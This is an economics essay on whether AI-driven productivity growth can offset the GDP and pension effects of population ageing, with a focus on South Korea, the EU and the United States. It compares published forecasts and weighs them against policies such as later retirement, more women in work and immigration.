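Annual rates can also mislead, because most of these forecasts cover ten years while ageing continues for decades. The table therefore compares totals. For each of the three American forecasts, the total is the TFP gain divided by a labour share of 0.6, which allows for the extra capital that firms install when productivity rises.

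| Forecast | Period | Total gain in output per worker (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | 10 years | 1 |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues, United States | 10 years | 2–6 |
| Briggs and Kodnani, United States | 10 years | 15 |
| Chang and colleagues, South Korea | 27 years | 4–12 |
| Georgieva, advanced Asia, if the boost lasts until 2050 | 24 years | 12–24 |

To offset the effect of ageing on GDP per head, the EU and Japan each need about 13 log points of extra growth by 2070, and South Korea needs 27 by 2048. Ten years of the gains in the highest American forecast would offset all of the EU's loss and half of South Korea's. The IMF's 2024 forecast would offset at most half of the EU's loss, unless AI kept adding to growth after the first ten years. Acemoglu's forecast would offset very little of these losses.

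His formula can also be used to calculate how capable and widespread AI would have to be to offset ageing. If AI cuts the cost of the work it affects by 30%, it would have to affect about 27% of all work in the EU by 2070 and about half in South Korea by 2048. For a country with many office workers, 27% by 2070 seems well within reach of current technology. Reaching half by 2048 would require AI to affect a good deal of physical work, where progress has been slower. The formula is only approximate for changes this large, because the work that AI does not affect takes up a growing share of costs.

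### Countries that choose when to automate

All the projections above treat the spread of AI as given. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) instead models adoption as a choice. Its model divides the world into 17 regions, whose people save, work, retire and die at ages up to 100, and capital moves to wherever it earns most. Each year, producers in a region use either their 2017 technology or the newest automated technology, whichever yields more output.

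The newest technology uses more capital and highly skilled labour and less labour of other kinds. Benzell and colleagues project capital's share of American income under three speeds of technological progress. The share was 34% in 2017 and would reach 37% by 2050 if recent trends continue, 44% if AI speeds them up, and 60% with what they call transformative AI.

Automation is profitable only where workers already have a lot of capital. Benzell and colleagues calibrate their model so that raising capital's share by one percentage point in the United States adds 0.3% to output with the same workers and machines. By the same formula, a country with about three quarters as much capital per worker gains nothing, and one with half as much loses about 0.4%. More advanced automation can therefore spread more slowly. In their projections, China adopts the newest technology in 2024 if recent trends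 continue, but only in 2042 with transformative AI. India, Brazil and most of Africa do not adopt it this century in any scenario.

Benzell and colleagues run the model with two UN population forecasts, so its results indicate how much a smaller workforce speeds up adoption. The 2024 forecast puts the world's population in 2100 at 9.7 billion, down from 10.4 billion in the 2017 forecast, and China's at 0.63 billion, down from 1.03 billion. With transformative AI, the newer forecast brings adoption forward by one year in western Europe, two in China and six in eastern Europe. Benzell and colleagues conclude that the change of forecast has little effect on adoption.

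Even this small effect may come less from scarce workers than from cheap capital. Older populations hold more savings, which lowers interest rates everywhere. Former Soviet Central Asia also automates earlier under the newer forecast, although that forecast gives it about 40% more people in 2100. Since its workers are not scarcer, cheaper capital is the likely reason.

In the version without faster AI, automation does almost nothing to offset the decline in China's workforce. The newer population forecast halves the number of Chinese people aged 25–54 in 2100 and cuts China's GDP by 48%. Capital goes elsewhere as the workforce shrinks, and wages end up only 2% higher. The standard growth model predicts this result, which is the opposite of what Acemoglu and colleagues infer from the past seventy years.

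With transformative AI, output recovers for the world as a whole but not for every country.

| GDP in 2100 (trillions of 2017 dollars) | 2017 forecast, recent trends | 2024 forecast, recent trends | 2024 forecast, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 852 | 768 | 942 |
| United States | 96 | 111 | 238 |
| China | 218 | 115 | 160 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 37 | 30 | 23 |

The world more than makes up the 10% of output it lost between the two forecasts. China recovers less than half of its loss, and sub-Saharan Africa ends up poorer than it would be without transformative AI, because investors move their money to countries that automate. The world's gains also come late. In 2050, transformative AI raises American GDP by 90% but world GDP by only 2%, and China's GDP is 17% lower than without it. An old country that adopts early can therefore offset its losses, partly at the expense of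 younger countries.

The loss in this comparison comes only from seven years of revisions to the UN's forecast, a smaller change than ageing as a whole. The American gain also depends on the United States remaining more productive than China all century and keeping its corporate taxes low. Benzell and colleagues fix the pace of technical progress in advance, so their model leaves out Jones's main worry, that a shrinking population will produce fewer new ideas. With half a child fewer per woman, their forecast of world GDP in 2100 is 32% lower, but GDP per head is almost unchanged.

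### Older workers, women and migrants

There are less speculative ways than AI to offset ageing. In their Global Issues article, the four IMF economists estimate the effects of two of them for South Korea. One is to raise older people's participation in paid work by three percentage points and halve the participation gap between women and men. The other is to help workers and capital move to more productive firms, for example by making it easier to open or close a business.

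| Change in South Korea | Growth (points a year) | Share of the ageing loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI, weakest to strongest scenario | 0.15–0.44 | 23–66% |
| Workers and capital move to better firms | 0.22 | 33% |
| More older people and women in work | 0.13 | 20% |

The economists conclude that together these changes can more than offset the loss of 0.67 points. This is true in the strongest AI scenario, where the changes add up to 0.79 points. In the weakest, they add up to 0.50 points, leaving a quarter of the loss. Without any AI gain, the two labour and business reforms would offset about half of it.

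Adding the gains together also assumes that they don't interfere with each other, which is doubtful. The gain from better firms comes from narrowing the productivity gap between the best and worst firms, but Chang and colleagues warn that AI may widen that gap because large firms benefit most. If labour scarcity does drive automation, bringing more people into work would also weaken the reason to automate, as immigration seems to have done in the American factories that Lewis studied.

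The case for later retirement and more women in work is stronger worldwide. Gruss and colleagues combine three policies: better health for workers over 50, a higher effective retirement age where people live 20 years or more after retiring, and closing three quarters of the gap between men's and women's participation by 2040. Together they add about 0.6 percentage points a year to world growth in 2025–50, offsetting almost three quarters of the loss from population change. The gains vary widely between countries. India gains most because so few Indian women are in paid work, and Sweden gains least because it has already made many of these changes.

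These policies are hard to carry out, but they need no new technology. Gruss and Noureldin (2025) point out that for most countries the assumed improvements are similar to those of the past two decades. Women's labour force participation in South Korea, for example, has risen from 43% in the 1980s to 56%, compared with about 73% for men. Older people are also healthier. On average, a 70-year-old in 2022 did as well on tests of memory and reasoning as a 53-year-old did in 2000. Gruss and colleagues assume that better health will keep people working, but they find a much larger effect for people in their fifties than for those in their sixties and seventies. Pension rules, outdated skills or employers' prejudice may keep the older group out of work.

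Each of these changes also brings only a one-time gain. After South Korea has closed the gap between men and women, its workforce will go on shrinking with no further gain from that change. AI could in principle keep adding to growth for longer.

Immigration adds people of working age immediately. In the best AI scenario, South Korea's annual growth would still fall short by 0.23 percentage points. Given the country's labour share, closing that gap would take about 0.4% more workers each year. That is roughly 155,000 extra working-age immigrants a year at first, if they were as productive as the average Korean. Replacing everyone the working-age population lost in 2025 would have taken nearly 400,000.

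Benzell and colleagues estimate that if the United States admitted no net immigrants after 2025, its GDP would be 12% lower in 2050 and 39% lower in 2100. Ageing alone lowers South Korea's output by 16.5% by 2050. World GDP would fall by less than 5% without US immigration, and even that is an overestimate, because the model does not count the work that would-be migrants would do in their home countries. Migration mostly moves the labour shortage from one country to another, so it helps South Korea only as long as other countries have workers to spare.

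### Pensions when wages are a smaller part of income

Later retirement and more women in work have another advantage over automation because they add to the wages on which pension contributions are paid. A pension system funded only from wages must raise its contribution rate when wages fall as a share of GDP. If pensions cost 10% of GDP, a fall in the wage share from 60% to 40% raises the rate from 16.7% to 25%, even if GDP does not fall.

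Automation could therefore raise GDP without helping a pension fund. In the best Korean scenario, AI raises output by 12.6%. If it also reduced the labour share from 0.517 to 0.459, total wages would be the same as without AI. AI would then offset two thirds of the GDP loss but none of the fund's loss. Chang and colleagues do not report how far the labour share falls in their scenarios, but AI replaces workers in all of them.

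Benzell and colleagues calculate the effect for the United States with transformative AI. The second row of the table combines income, consumption and payroll taxes as a share of household income.

| United States | 2050, recent trends | 2050, transformative AI | 2100, recent trends | 2100, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax rate | 22.2% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| Total tax on household income | 40.4% | 24.0% | 47.0% | 25.9% |

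Americans would pay far less tax overall but a much higher rate on their wages. In 2050, GDP is 90% higher than without transformative AI, but total wages are only about 21% higher, because labour's share of income has fallen from 63% to 40%. Household taxes fall partly because company taxes, which the second row leaves out, grow with profits. Benzell and colleagues find that taxes on labour in western Europe, and in China before it automates, would approach 100% unless governments cut benefits.

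These payroll rates depend on how generous pensions are. Benzell and colleagues keep the average pension in line with national income per head, which includes income from capital. Pensioners therefore share in the gains from AI, while contributors pay out of wages alone. If pensions followed wages instead, a falling labour share would not raise the contribution rate, but pensioners, like workers, would fall behind people who own shares and property.

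A government that wants pensioners to share in the gains from automation has to tax something other than wages. Benzell and colleagues recommend taxing consumption or capital income. A consumption tax reaches the owners of capital when they spend their profits, but it also takes back part of each pension. A tax on capital income falls more directly on the income that automation creates. But in their model, capital moves to the countries where it earns most after tax, and low corporate taxes help the United States to attract it. An ageing country that taxed capital income heavily could lose the investment it was relying on to replace its workers, unless other countries did the same.

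Asia Business Daily's *Trend Number of Employed Persons to Decline from 2032* reports a Bank of Korea projection that South Korea's pension and medical spending will reach 20% of GDP by 2050. The IMF expects public debt of 90–130% of GDP by then if growth slows and the government does nothing, according to Global Issues' *As Korea Ages, Fiscal Reforms Can Help Safeguard Government Finances* (2026). It lists AI among the things that would ease the pressure. Funding all of the pension and medical spending from a levy on wages would require a rate of 39% at today's labour share of income, or 44% at a share of 0.459. The rate would be 20% if the government could apply the levy to all income in the economy.
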